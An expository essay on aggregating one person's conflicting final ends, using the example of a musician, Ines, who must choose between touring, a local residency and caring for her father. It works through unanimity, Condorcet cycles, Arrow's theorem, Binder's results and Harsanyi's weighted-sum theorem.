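# Combining one agent's conflicting final ends: Harsanyi's theorem, Nash bargaining and other rules

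## One agent with several final ends, modelled as a committee

A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Most people have several and few can fully achieve them all, so they need a way to trade one off against another. A common method in decision theory is to treat each end as a committee member with its own preferences, and then look for the rule the committee should use to make decisions. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports adding up the members' utilities with weights. The mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying their gains instead. Both had groups of separate people in mind, so applying their rules to a single agent takes some care.

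The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2004) lists valuable "in itself" and valuable "for its own sake" as names for the same thing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* distinguishes intrinsic value, which a thing has insofar as its value depends on its internal properties, from final value, which it has if it is valuable as an end. Only final value matters here. For example, Ines, a musician whose father needs care, wants him looked after for his own sake, even though he matters to her partly because of a relation, namely that he is her father.

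Music is her other final end. If she played only to earn money for a carer, she would face a hard calculation but no conflict of final ends, because she could rank every option by how well it served her father. But music and care serve no shared further goal that she could use to decide how much of each to have. Two ends conflict, in the sense used here, when no available option is best for both.

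Ines might try to reason about the ends themselves. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Richardson (1994) argues that people can determine their ends rationally. The committee method applies if she still wants both ends after any such reasoning.

Her options have one clear order when judged by music alone and another when judged by care alone, but she has no overall order of her own. Economists had already studied that problem for groups when Kenneth May applied the idea to individuals in a 1954 article. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) describes the core of the approach as deriving choices by supposing that the decision-maker consults a family of "fictitious selves", also known as motivations or priorities. Binder (2019), in *Plural Identities and Preference Formation*, calls the task an "intra-personal aggregation problem", in which a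 person has to get from several possibly conflicting values to one all-things-considered preference.

Theorists call an end treated in this way a subagent. The term doesn't imply that the agent contains several people. Modelling ends as subagents lets theorists apply theorems about groups of people, but they have to check, for each rule, whether those theorems still mean anything when the members are ends.

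### Ines's options

Ines can tour, take a residency with a local ensemble, or care for her father full-time. The options have these values for her two ends.

| Option | Music | Care |
|---|---|---|
| A: tour | 10 | 0 |
| B: local residency | 9 | 3 |
| C: full-time care | 0 | 10 |

The numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are defined using lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a stated probability. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its expected value (the average of the numbers, weighted by the probabilities) is higher. The 9 for the residency therefore means that, judged by music alone, the residency for certain is exactly as good as a lottery that gives the tour with probability 0.9 and full-time care with probability 0.1. Judged by care alone, the residency is exactly as good as a lottery that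 gives full-time care with probability 0.3 and the tour with probability 0.7.

The zero point and unit of each scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling every number in the music column, or adding 50 to each, would not change music's ranking of lotteries. The 10 for music and the 10 for care therefore mark only the best of the three options for each end, and they are not equal amounts of anything. Any exchange rate between the columns is a weight that must come from outside the scales.

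Ines can choose lotteries among the offers. If she tosses a fair coin between the tour and full-time care, the expected utilities are (5, 5), although neither outcome has those utilities. The feasible set consists of all pairs of utilities that her options and lotteries can produce. On a graph with music along one axis and care along the other, it is the triangle with corners A, B and C.

The Pareto condition rules out much of the triangle. It requires that if every end ranks one option at least as high as another, and some end ranks it higher, then the agent ranks it higher too; if all the ends are indifferent, so is the agent. This rules out the coin toss at (5, 5), because both ends prefer a lottery that gives the residency with probability 2/3 and full-time care otherwise, which is worth (6, 5⅓). The remaining points, where neither end can gain unless the other loses, make up the Pareto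 frontier. For Ines, this is two line segments, from A to B and from B to C.

Every point on the stretch from B to C is a lottery that gives B with probability t and C with probability 1 − t. It is worth 9t for music, because C adds nothing there, and 3t + 10(1 − t) for care, which makes (9t, 10 − 7t). Every point on the stretch from A to B is a lottery that gives B with probability s and A otherwise, and it is worth (10 − s, 3s).

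The trade-off between music and care changes sharply at B. Moving from A to B gives up one unit of music and gains three units of care. Beyond B, each unit of music given up gains only 7/9 of a unit of care. Rescaling either column would change both rates, but the first would stay nearly four times the second. This makes the residency look like a natural compromise, and several rules pick it, while others go past it towards C.

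Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a similar example, with options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). Their middle option gives each side seven-tenths of its best result. Ines's middle option gives music nine-tenths and care three-tenths, and this imbalance helps show where the rules give different results.

### Ends, selves and moral theories

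Theorists have put at least three different things on inner committees, and results travel between them less freely than the shared mathematics suggests.

Ines holds both of her ends now and doesn't expect to outgrow either. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) deals with people whose values change over time, and treats a person's past, present and possible future selves as the committee whose attitudes need combining. In one of its examples, Aneri must choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. She currently values self-direction a little less than conformity, and knows police work would probably make her value conformity more. Her choice therefore affects which selves are on the committee. Ines's choice, as described, has no such effect, but it would if a few years of touring could make her stop caring about her father.

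Selves at different times also act in turn, each controlling its own period of life, and a later self may undo what an earlier one arranged. *The prisoners may be in two minds* (2003) contrasts a model of this kind, in which each future self chooses its own behaviour, with one in which several selves coexist in one person.

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, the committee members are moral theories. The agent has some credence, or degree of belief, in each theory and wants to know how to act before finding out which is right. These credences serve as the weights, so a theory's total influence does not depend on how many times it is counted. Two identical copies with credence 0.25 each together have the same influence as a single copy with 0.5. Ines has no such weights, because she is not unsure whether music or care is the correct end. Nor is her compromise a hedge against error. She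 could learn every relevant fact and still want both ends, whereas someone torn between two moral theories might learn that one is false and be glad to drop it.

The structure of the problem does carry over. Each case has a feasible set and a Pareto frontier, and in each it is hard to compare one member's units with another's. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that no theory's utilities have a privileged zero or unit, and utilities for music or care have none either.

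Strategic voting is also much less of a problem for one person than for a committee. Committee members can gain by misreporting their preferences, but Pettigrew points out that a person combining her selves works from their true preferences. He allows that a present self might cultivate a dislike to swing the result. Ines could presumably do this by talking herself into hating life on the road.

When two firms bargain and fail to agree, each goes its own way, and that outcome affects what each can demand. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that theories bargain only metaphorically, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. Both points also apply to Ines's ends.

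### Acting only when the ends agree

The least demanding rule for a committee is to act only on unanimity. Ines would move from one option to another only if neither end lost and at least one gained. In the post *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues for modelling agents this way. His example is someone who prefers a pizza with both pepperoni and mushroom to one with either alone, and either to plain cheese, but who never swaps pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. A committee of two, each with a veto, would behave the same way if one member cared only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom. Wentworth claims that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that do not run in a circle. The smallest number of members it needs is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for both the pizza example and Ines.

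Unanimity does not rank any of Ines's offers above another. A scores higher than B on music, by 10 to 9, but B scores higher on care, by 3 to 0. B is better than C for music and worse for care. A is the best of the three for music and the worst for care, and C is the reverse. Unanimity does rule out lotteries such as the coin toss at (5, 5), but it cannot rank any two points on the frontier.

Unanimity leaves the tour and the residency unranked, which is different from indifference. If Ines were indifferent between them, she would prefer a slightly better tour, worth (10.1, 0.1), to the residency. Under unanimity she does not, because the better tour still scores only 0.1 for care, while the residency scores 3. Wentworth reads such a gap as a preference for staying put. On that reading, Ines keeps touring if she is already on tour and keeps caring if she is already at home, so where she ends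 up depends on where she began. If she receives all three offers at once and has no current position to keep, this reading gives her no guidance.

Bade and Segal-Halevi (2020), in *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families*, prove a lemma that shows exactly how weak the unanimity rule is. They study families whose members must share one bundle of goods. The members unanimously rank one bundle at least as high as another if and only if every complete ranking that respects the Pareto condition does so too. This is because, if even one member disagrees, a weighted sum that gives that member enough weight will rank the bundles as that member does. In Ines's case, the tour ranks highest if music is counted four times, but full-time care ranks highest if care is counted twice. Such rankings are all guaranteed to agree only where her ends are unanimous, so any rule that settles more of her choice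 must add something to unanimity.

She may not need to go further. Many decision theorists see nothing irrational in leaving some pairs of options unranked. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) note in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted the assumption that an agent can rank every pair, and that Robert Aumann found it hard to accept even as an ideal.

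Their own theorems address what happens to the committee under uncertainty, a question Wentworth had left open. Suppose a ranking of lotteries leaves some pairs unranked but satisfies a continuity condition and the independence axiom, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change which is preferred. If there are finitely many outcomes, the ranking is always that of some committee of expected-utility maximisers that decides by unanimity. This can fail in very large spaces of lotteries. The result concerns an agent's preferences, and a mind could have such preferences without containing separate parts.

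Unanimity has its own odd consequences when lotteries are involved. Suppose Ines could also teach part-time, at (4, 4). Both ends rank a coin toss between the tour and full-time care, at (5, 5), above teaching, so under unanimity she should toss the coin. Yet unanimity would not have her choose either the tour or full-time care over teaching. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, constructs a similar case with apples and oranges. He finds it plausible that nobody should prefer a lottery to a sure thing without preferring at least one of its outcomes to it. He proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences have enough gaps, and he develops a theory that gives up independence. The problem does not arise for an agent whose preferences have no gaps.

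Wentworth later withdrew his defence of the rule. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth 2023), a follow-up written with a co-author, describes two people who share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. John ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, and David ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if the offers come in the wrong order they get stuck, since John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. They can do better by signing a contract in advance under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that anchovy turns up as often as before, they get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer. The committee therefore does better by its members' own standards if it fills in the gaps in its ranking.

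The argument is informal and assumes that both people expect the same offers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment on the post that the argument considers only one way to act on incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. He accepts that this veto can leave an agent worse off than necessary, but denies that every agent who avoids such losses must be maximising a single utility function.

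Even if the argument fully succeeds, it gives Ines a reason to have a complete ranking without favouring any particular one. Wentworth's post leaves the choice among rankings as a bargaining problem. If she faces only one decision, she has even less reason to have a complete ranking, because she can take any of the three offers without passing up something better for both ends.

To choose a point on the line from A through B to C, Ines needs more than each end's order of preference, because the ends cannot be combined satisfactorily from rankings alone. The utilities in the table also lack a common scale. Structural rationality, the requirement that an agent's attitudes fit together whatever their content, may pick out one rule and its settings, or it may only rule some out and leave her resulting goal partly arbitrary. A further difficulty, which Rosinger (2005) raises in *PIIPTI, or the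 Principle of Increasing Irrelevance of Preference Type Information*, is that choosing a solution concept is itself a decision with several conflicting objectives.

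## Why rankings alone cannot combine the ends

If Ines could combine her ends using only how each one ranks her options, she would not need the numbers in the table or an exchange rate between the columns. The obvious rule to try is majority rule, under which she prefers one option to another if more of her ends favour it. With only two ends, this rule gives a tie whenever they disagree, so suppose that she has a third end, keeping up her old friendships for their own sake, and that orchestras in three cities offer her jobs.

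| End | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Porto | Lyon | Graz |
| Care | Lyon | Graz | Porto |
| Friendship | Graz | Porto | Lyon |

Porto beats Lyon on music and friendship, Lyon beats Graz on music and care, and Graz beats Porto on care and friendship. The ranking on each end is consistent, but majority rule across the three ends produces a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern among voters in 1785.

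Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, list the problems with such a cycle. No city is best, because each loses to another. If Ines drops a city as soon as it loses a comparison, the order of the comparisons determines where she goes. She ends up in Lyon if she compares Porto and Graz first, and in Porto if she compares Lyon and Graz first. If she would pay a little for each swap she prefers, she could pay for three swaps and be back where she started.

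Her original offers produce no cycle, but majority rule still handles them badly. The music and care rankings are opposite on every pair, so the friendship ranking decides the result, even if friendship matters far less to her than the other two.

### May's experiment

Some people seem to choose whichever option is better on most attributes. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

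| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Y | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| Z | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

X beats Y on two of the three attributes, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Seventeen students chose in a circle, and all 17 preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, as majority rule across the attributes predicts. If those students had just been careless, about half of the circles should have run the other way. The other 45 students ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

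Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that the experiment was informal and the choices were hypothetical. They also conclude that majority rule had limited appeal for these students. They think it would tempt more people if one option beat another on eleven attributes out of twelve, all equally important and hard to trade off. But even a rule that requires winning on eleven of twelve attributes can produce a cycle once there are twelve options.

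Later evidence is mixed, and it comes from choices between gambles, which are quite different from conflicts of final ends. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that cycles did not appear even in an experiment where a general model that includes majority rule implied they must occur. In *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018), Butler and Pogrebna designed pairs of lotteries to produce cycles, and they argue that random error around consistent preferences does not explain their results.

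### Arrow's theorem with ends in place of voters

The cycle might be a defect of majority rule alone. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, shows that the problem is much wider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions on a rule for combining rankings, which come to this when ends replace voters:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule must work whatever order each end puts the options in. Three options allow 13 orders, counting ties, so three ends allow 2,197 combinations.
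- Ordering: the rule must always rank all the options, perhaps with ties, and never in a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if every end ranks one option above another, so does the agent.
- Non-dictatorship: no single end may settle every pair on which it has a strict preference, regardless of the others. Such an end would have absolute priority in the agent's mind, and the rest could at most break its ties.
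- Pairwise independence: if the ends' rankings of two options stay the same, so must the agent's, wherever the ends place any third option. Arrow's name for this was independence of irrelevant alternatives, which bargaining theory uses for a different condition.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five if there are more than two options.

If friendship is removed from the table of cities, only music and care remain, and the reasoning is short. Suppose the rule follows music and ranks Porto above Lyon. Both ends rank Lyon above Graz, so the agent must too, and must therefore rank Porto above Graz, even though care ranks Graz above Porto. By pairwise independence, music's ranking must then prevail whenever the two ends disagree in this way about Porto and Graz. Other combinations of rankings extend the result from pair to pair until music prevails on every pair. If the rule had followed care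 at the start, similar steps would have made care the dictator. Ranking Porto and Lyon equal does not avoid a dictator, because Porto would still have to rank above Graz, against care.

Plott, Little and Parks (1975), in *Individual Choice when Objects have "Ordinal" Properties*, reached a similar result for individual choice. Their own loose summary is that if objects have only ordinal properties and a person's choices among them are transitive, then one property dictates the choices. List, in *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, extends the problem to groups whose members rank policies separately on growth, employment and ecological sustainability. Even if the members' rankings on each dimension are structured enough to prevent a cycle on that dimension, Arrow's other conditions make one dimension dominant. List thinks a strict hierarchy of dimensions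 can be defensible where people agree on the dimensions' order of importance.

Making one end dictatorial wrongs nobody, so the political objection to dictators does not apply within one mind. But such a hierarchy fits Ines badly, because if music had absolute priority, she would leave her father for a marginally better orchestra. Binder (2014), in the original article version of *Plural identities and preference formation*, notes that David Kelsey discussed in 1986 how counter-intuitive a weaker form of such control seems when the objectives are very narrow. For example, if playing Brahms were one of Ines's ends, it could determine how she lives. Someone who rejects such a hierarchy and still cannot form an ordering might stop looking for the best option and take one that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing.

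Also in 1986, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to the individual decision-maker in an essay named after Goethe's Faust, who complains of two souls in his breast. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questions the common view that individual choice is much easier to analyse. On that view, if a person's choices satisfy plausible axioms, an observer can interpret them as maximising expected utility on a single scale. This assumes that the person's choices are already consistent, and Ines's are not yet.

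### Relaxing the conditions

One might relax the ordering condition so that strict preference must be transitive but ties need not be. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if Arrow's other conditions, apart from non-dictatorship, still hold, there is a group of ends whose unanimous strict preferences the agent always adopts. The agent also never goes against a strict preference of any end in the group. The unanimity rule, with the pairs it leaves unranked treated as ties, is the case in which the group includes every end.

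Dropping pairwise independence allows more decisive rules, such as the Borda count, which gives an option points for its place in each ranking. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, each of Ines's cities gets six. Suppose an orchestra in Bergen then makes an offer that every end ranks immediately below Porto's. With four points for first place, the totals become nine for Porto, eight for Graz, seven for Lyon and six for Bergen. Ines now goes to Porto because of an offer she has no reason to accept. If the new offer had instead been a slightly worse copy of the Lyon job, she would have gone to Lyon.

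People often defend pairwise independence in elections by arguing that rules without it invite strategic voting. That is a minor worry within one person, but the Borda count has a different fault in Ines's case. It treats every place in a ranking as an equal step, and the number of places between two options depends on which other options are on the list.

### Ends that rank only some options

Arrow assumes that every end ranks every pair of options, but Ines's love of music may give her no ranking of two flats. Binder studies ends with such gaps. Binder's first theorem keeps the unrestricted domain and requires the agent's overall preference to be transitive. For every pair of options, there must also be some end whose ranking determines the overall preference when no other end ranks that pair. Finally, an overall preference must stay the same if the ends that supported it still do and no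 end that lacked a ranking of the pair comes to oppose it. With at least two ends and three options, these conditions imply that the overall preference follows all of one end's strict preferences and has a gap wherever that end does. If that end is music, and it doesn't rank the flats, Ines has no overall preference between them even if one is next door to her father.

She cannot safely use care's rankings to fill the gaps in music's. Suppose that in terms of music, a third flat ranks above the first, but the second is not ranked against either. In terms of care, the first ranks above the second and the second above the third. Filling music's gaps with care's rankings then creates a cycle in which the first flat ranks above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first.

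Binder's second theorem assumes that when only one end ranks a pair, that end decides it, which spreads control more evenly. With four or more options, this can produce cycles even if the ends never disagree about a pair. Suppose music ranks Porto above Lyon and Graz above Bergen, care ranks Lyon above Graz and Bergen above Porto, and neither ranks any other pair. Ines then prefers Porto to Lyon, Lyon to Graz, Graz to Bergen and Bergen to Porto.

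Binder avoids this problem by requiring some overlap between the ends. If one end ranks A above B, and the same end or another ranks B above C, then some end must rank A above C. The agent can then prefer one option to another whenever some end favours it and none opposes it, and these preferences will be transitive without any one end always overriding the others. Ines's original offers meet the requirement because music and care rank them in opposite orders. For those offers, though, Binder's rule is the same as unanimity, which leaves all three unranked.

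### Whether the theorem applies to one set of ends

A voting rule has to handle many combinations of rankings because voters can change their minds. Ines, however, has one set of ends, and how well a job serves each of them depends on facts about the job. Hurley (1985), in *Supervenience and the possibility of coherence*, argues that Arrow's conditions clash with this dependence of value judgements on facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one strand of her argument is that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank given options only one way. The tour could rank above full-time care on the criterion of care only if something about the offers changed. For example, Ines's father might be able to come on tour, but that would be a different option. An unrestricted domain therefore requires the rule to cover cases that cannot arise.

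Binder defends the wide domain partly because a procedure for combining ends should work for different people, whose ends differ. This gives a theorist a good reason to want generality, but it gives Ines less reason to coordinate her ranking with the one she would have if her ends ranked the options differently. The economist Ian Little objected to Arrow in 1952 that a change of tastes may bring a new ordering with no particular relation to the old one. This objection applies less to Plott, Little and Parks because, as Binder notes, they work with a fixed set of rankings.

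In 1976, Parks and, independently, Kemp and Ng proved versions of Arrow's theorem for a single set of rankings. These versions replace pairwise independence with neutrality. Neutrality requires that if each end ranks one pair of options the same way it ranks another, the agent must also rank both pairs the same way. There is a similar dispute in the philosophy of science, where Samir Okasha applied Arrow's theorem in 2011 to choosing theories by fit, simplicity and scope. Michael Morreau gave a reason to think that the theorem does not apply there, but also showed that the versions for a single set of rankings sometimes might.

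Under neutrality, the residency can never be the single best of Ines's original offers. Her two ends disagree about the tour and the residency in the same way as they do about the residency and full-time care, so she must settle both pairs the same way. If she follows care, she ranks full-time care first, the residency second and the tour third. If she follows music, the order is reversed. If she favors neither end, all three options tie.

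This counts against neutrality more than against the residency. Paul Samuelson ridiculed the condition with an example about redistributing chocolate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case about money. A transfer from Peter to Paul helps Paul and hurts Peter, whether Peter is rich and Paul is poor or the other way around. Under neutrality, we cannot approve the transfer in the first case without also approving it in the second. Ines likewise has good reason to treat her two pairs of options differently. Moving from the tour to the residency means giving up one unit of music, while moving from the residency to full-time care means giving up nine.

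### What the rankings leave out

Rejecting neutrality lets Ines treat the two pairs differently, but to decide how, she needs some information about how strongly each end favours an option. Grades would provide a little of this information. If she graded the options from excellent to terrible on each of three ends, she could rank them by their median grade, and this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. The rule works only if "good" for music means the same as "good" for care. Morreau proved in 2016 that an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's holds if the thresholds for awarding grades can differ widely.

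Utilities carry more information than rankings, but Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that giving each end its own utility scale does not by itself avoid the impossibility. Pairwise independence still restricts Ines to the two options she is comparing, and because the units are arbitrary, a loss of one unit of music could just as well be a loss of a hundred. She can tell that the loss is small only by comparing it with a third option, such as full-time care at 0. A rule can avoid this problem by putting the ends on a common scale, as Harsanyi's weighted sum does, or by using information beyond the pair, as Nash's solution does when it measures gains from a disagreement point.

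## Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum

To use a weighted sum, Ines multiplies each end's utility by a fixed weight, adds the results and takes the option with the highest total. Utilitarians had long applied the same recipe to the welfare of different people, without much argument for adding in particular. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025), Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all defended utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived it from premises that don't mention sums. With ends in place of people, the premises are:

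- Each end ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The agent's overall ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility.
- The Pareto condition links the two, for lotteries as well as for sure outcomes.

If all three hold, there are fixed weights for which

overall utility = (weight on music × music's utility) + (weight on care × care's utility) + a constant.

The constant makes no difference to any choice. The formula extends to any finite number of ends.

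Harsanyi wrote about societies, but others have applied his theorem more widely. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, explicitly includes the competing interests of a single individual. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, came to the theorem through moral uncertainty and through agents made up of other agents.

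### Why the premises lead to a sum

Suppose Ines gets a fourth offer, a part-time orchestra post near her father's home, worth 7 for music and 4 for care. A lottery that gives the residency with probability 1/2, the tour with probability 1/4 and full-time care with probability 1/4 is also worth 7 for music and 4 for care. The post and the lottery are equally good for each end, so by the Pareto condition Ines must be indifferent between them. The same goes for any two prospects with the same pair of utilities, so her overall utility depends only on that pair.

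The triangle of feasible pairs can be pictured lying flat on a table, with Ines's overall utility as a height above each point. If a fair coin decides between any two lotteries, the expected utilities for music and care are each halfway between their values in the two lotteries. The coin toss is therefore the midpoint of the line joining them. Ines's overall utility is also an expected utility, so the height above the midpoint must be halfway between the heights at the ends. Other probabilities give other points on the line, and the height changes in proportion. A surface that has a constant slope along every straight line is a plane. The height of a plane is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant, and the weights are its slopes in the two directions.

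The Pareto condition also requires both weights to be positive. The residency is worth (9, 3), while a lottery that gives the tour with probability 0.9 and full-time care with probability 0.1 is worth (9, 1). The two are equal for music and the residency is better for care, so Ines must prefer the residency, which requires a positive weight on care. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the lottery is worth (7, 3), and the same reasoning shows that the weight on music is positive.

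The main version of Harsanyi's 1955 theorem assumed only the indifference part of the Pareto condition, which allows zero or negative weights. Pitis uses this weaker assumption so that a group's ranking can go against a sociopath's wishes. An agent's ranking might likewise go against an urge she wants to frustrate, but hardly against an end she endorses.

The weights are not always unique. If Ines could choose only between the tour and full-time care, the utilities for music and care would add up to 10 in every lottery, and weights of 1 and 2 would rank all her lotteries the same way as weights of 5 and 6. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's proof relied on an unstated assumption that rules out such cases, roughly that any outcome for one person can occur with any outcome for another. Michael Resnik pointed out this assumption in 1983. The proof above works without it, and Ines's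 weights are unique, apart from multiplying both by the same number, because the residency is also an option.

### Ines's choice at different weights

Only the ratio of the weights matters for her choice. Let *r* be the weight on care divided by the weight on music. The tour then scores 10, the residency 9 + 3*r* and full-time care 10*r*.

| *r* | Tour | Residency | Full-time care |
|---|---|---|---|
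| 1/4 | 10 | 9.75 | 2.5 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 9/7 | 10 | 12.86 | 12.86 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

Ines tours if *r* is below 1/3, takes the residency if it is between 1/3 and 9/7, and cares for her father full-time if it is above 9/7. The residency gives three more units of care than touring and one fewer of music, so it has the higher weighted sum if 3*r* is more than 1. Full-time care gives seven more units of care than the residency and nine fewer of music, so it has the higher sum if 7*r* is more than 9.

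She never has to choose a lottery. Her overall utility for a lottery is an average of her utilities for its outcomes, so it can't exceed her utility for the best one. At *r* = 1/3, every lottery between the tour and the residency is as good as either job, and at *r* = 9/7, the same is true of lotteries between the residency and full-time care. At any other ratio, one offer is strictly best.

Under the weighted sum, an option also gains nothing merely by being moderate. The residency wins over a fairly wide range of ratios because it lies beyond the line from the tour to full-time care. The part-time teaching job considered earlier, at (4, 4), would lose at every ratio, because either the tour or full-time care would score more. A slight change in *r* can also change Ines's life a great deal. She gets 9 units of music when *r* is just below 9/7 and none when it is just above.

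A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the two ends matter equally. If the care column ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the same choices would switch at 1/30 and 9/70.

### Whether ends have attitudes to risk

A person can prefer a safe job to a gamble, but it is less obvious what it means to rank lotteries by music alone or health alone. The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* shows how much depends on what such a ranking means, using the example of a traveller who cares only about how far away a holiday is and how long it lasts.

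The traveller measures distance and duration on a scale from 0 to 1, and likes a trip with maximum distance and no time at the destination as much as a month at home. Either is better than no holiday. The travel agency also sells lotteries over trips, and the traveller treats a lottery's distance and duration as the averages for its possible trips. If overall value follows expected utility and depends only on distance and duration, it must equal distance plus duration. That is strange, because the traveller could have measured distance in kilometres or the logarithm of kilometres, and value can't be a sum on both scales.

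The result depends mostly on the averaging, which looks like a harmless convention. The traveller must treat an even chance of a very long trip or no trip as equal to a trip of half the distance and duration. This rules out diminishing value, where the first thousand kilometres matter more than the last. A commenter replied that one could call any proof a trick if it went from plausible premises to a surprising conclusion.

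The post's argument shows that kilometres, hours or concerts shouldn't be put straight into Harsanyi's formula. It is weaker against numbers that already represent how each end ranks lotteries. If extra distance has diminishing value, a desire for distance would rank the half-distance trip above the even chance, and its utility scale would reflect this. But this works only if each end has such a ranking.

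Ines may be able to rank risky options for her father's care by considering his interests. Steady help might be better for him than an even chance of full-time care or none, and whether it is depends partly on facts about him. Ranking risky options is harder when the end is health. Someone who wants to be healthy for its own sake might have to choose between a treatment that gives her ten more healthy years for certain and one that gives her an even chance of twenty or none. Her doctors can tell her what the treatments do, but not which prospect is better for health. She could ask what she would choose if only health were at stake, but she would then be supplying the attitude to risk herself.

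If Ines can't answer precisely, the result is a range of utilities. Suppose she can say only that, for music, the residency is worth between 8 and 9.5. The ratio at which she should switch from the tour to the residency could then be anywhere from 1/6 to 2/3. If *r* is 1/2, she won't know which to take, but if *r* is 1, she should take the residency whatever its utility within the range. So some choices can still have a clear answer when an end's attitudes to risk are vague.

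The premise about Ines's own ranking can also be disputed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that utility functions overlook that values may be incommensurable, and that a rational agent need not follow expected utility theory. Some critics of the theorem reject the independence axiom in particular.

### Ends with absolute priority

Philosophers say that one end has lexical priority over another when its priority is absolute, because a dictionary orders words by their second letters only when their first letters match. An agent with lexical priorities can satisfy the Pareto condition and rank every pair of lotteries consistently, but no weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi derived can represent her ranking.

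Ines violates the continuity axiom. Suppose she compares the tour, which gives no care, with two residencies that serve care equally, one of which has a better orchestra. She ranks the better residency first, the ordinary one second and the tour third. Continuity requires that some lottery between the better residency and the tour beat the ordinary residency, if the chance of the tour is small enough. No lottery does when care comes first, because even a tiny chance of the tour lowers the expected utility for care. No weight reproduces this ranking, because whatever *r* is, a gain in care of less than 1/*r* doesn't make up for losing one unit of music.

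For Ines's original three offers, the distinction doesn't affect her choice, since any ratio above 9/7 also leads to full-time care. But it would affect much of her daily life. If care came strictly first, she could not go out to rehearse when doing so added a one-in-a-billion chance that her father would fall while alone. Few people who say that family comes first behave like this. A large weight on care, or a utility scale that drops steeply when her father's safety is at stake, captures most of what they seem to mean and satisfies continuity. The theorem doesn't apply to someone who really would refuse every such risk.

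### When the value of one end depends on another

A less obvious problem with the Pareto condition arises when the value of one end depends on another. Ines may think that music is worth more if she also looks after her father, and that caring for him is worth more if she still has music. G. E. Moore used the term "organic unity" for a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

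Suppose Ines's overall utility is music plus care plus one-tenth of their product. If care is fixed at any level, she ranks lotteries by their expected music value, and likewise for care when music is fixed. The part-time post at (7, 4) scores 7 + 4 + 2.8 = 13.8. The lottery over her three original offers also has an expected value of (7, 4), but it scores only 12.35 because half of the time it gives her one end and none of the other. She therefore prefers the post, although the two options are equally good for each end. Pareto indifference fails here even though Ines follows expected utility.

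Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof illustrates the same assumption with two coin tosses. In the first, both ends do well on heads and badly on tails. In the second, the coin determines which end does well and which does badly. Each end has an even chance of doing well in either toss, so by the Pareto condition the two tosses are equally good. Ines prefers the first because of her product term. Someone who mainly wants at least one part of her life to go well would prefer the second.

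Indifference is easier to defend for separate people. If Ann gets an apple, Bob's strawberry need not change how good the apple is for Ann. Within one life, one good often changes the value of another. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), finds it implausible that health, education, food quality and similar dimensions contribute to a person's life independently of one another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk raise a similar worry about pleasure and achievement, which are closer to final ends. Both objections concern ways of measuring well-being, but they count just as much against applying the Pareto condition to ends.

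Ines can repair some of these failures by describing her ends better. If she plays better when she isn't worrying about her father, the music column should already include that. If she wants him to hear her play, and wants it for its own sake, she can add it as a third end with its own column. But if she adds a new end every time a sum gives the wrong answer, the Pareto condition will hold by construction, and the theorem will no longer constrain how she combines music with care.

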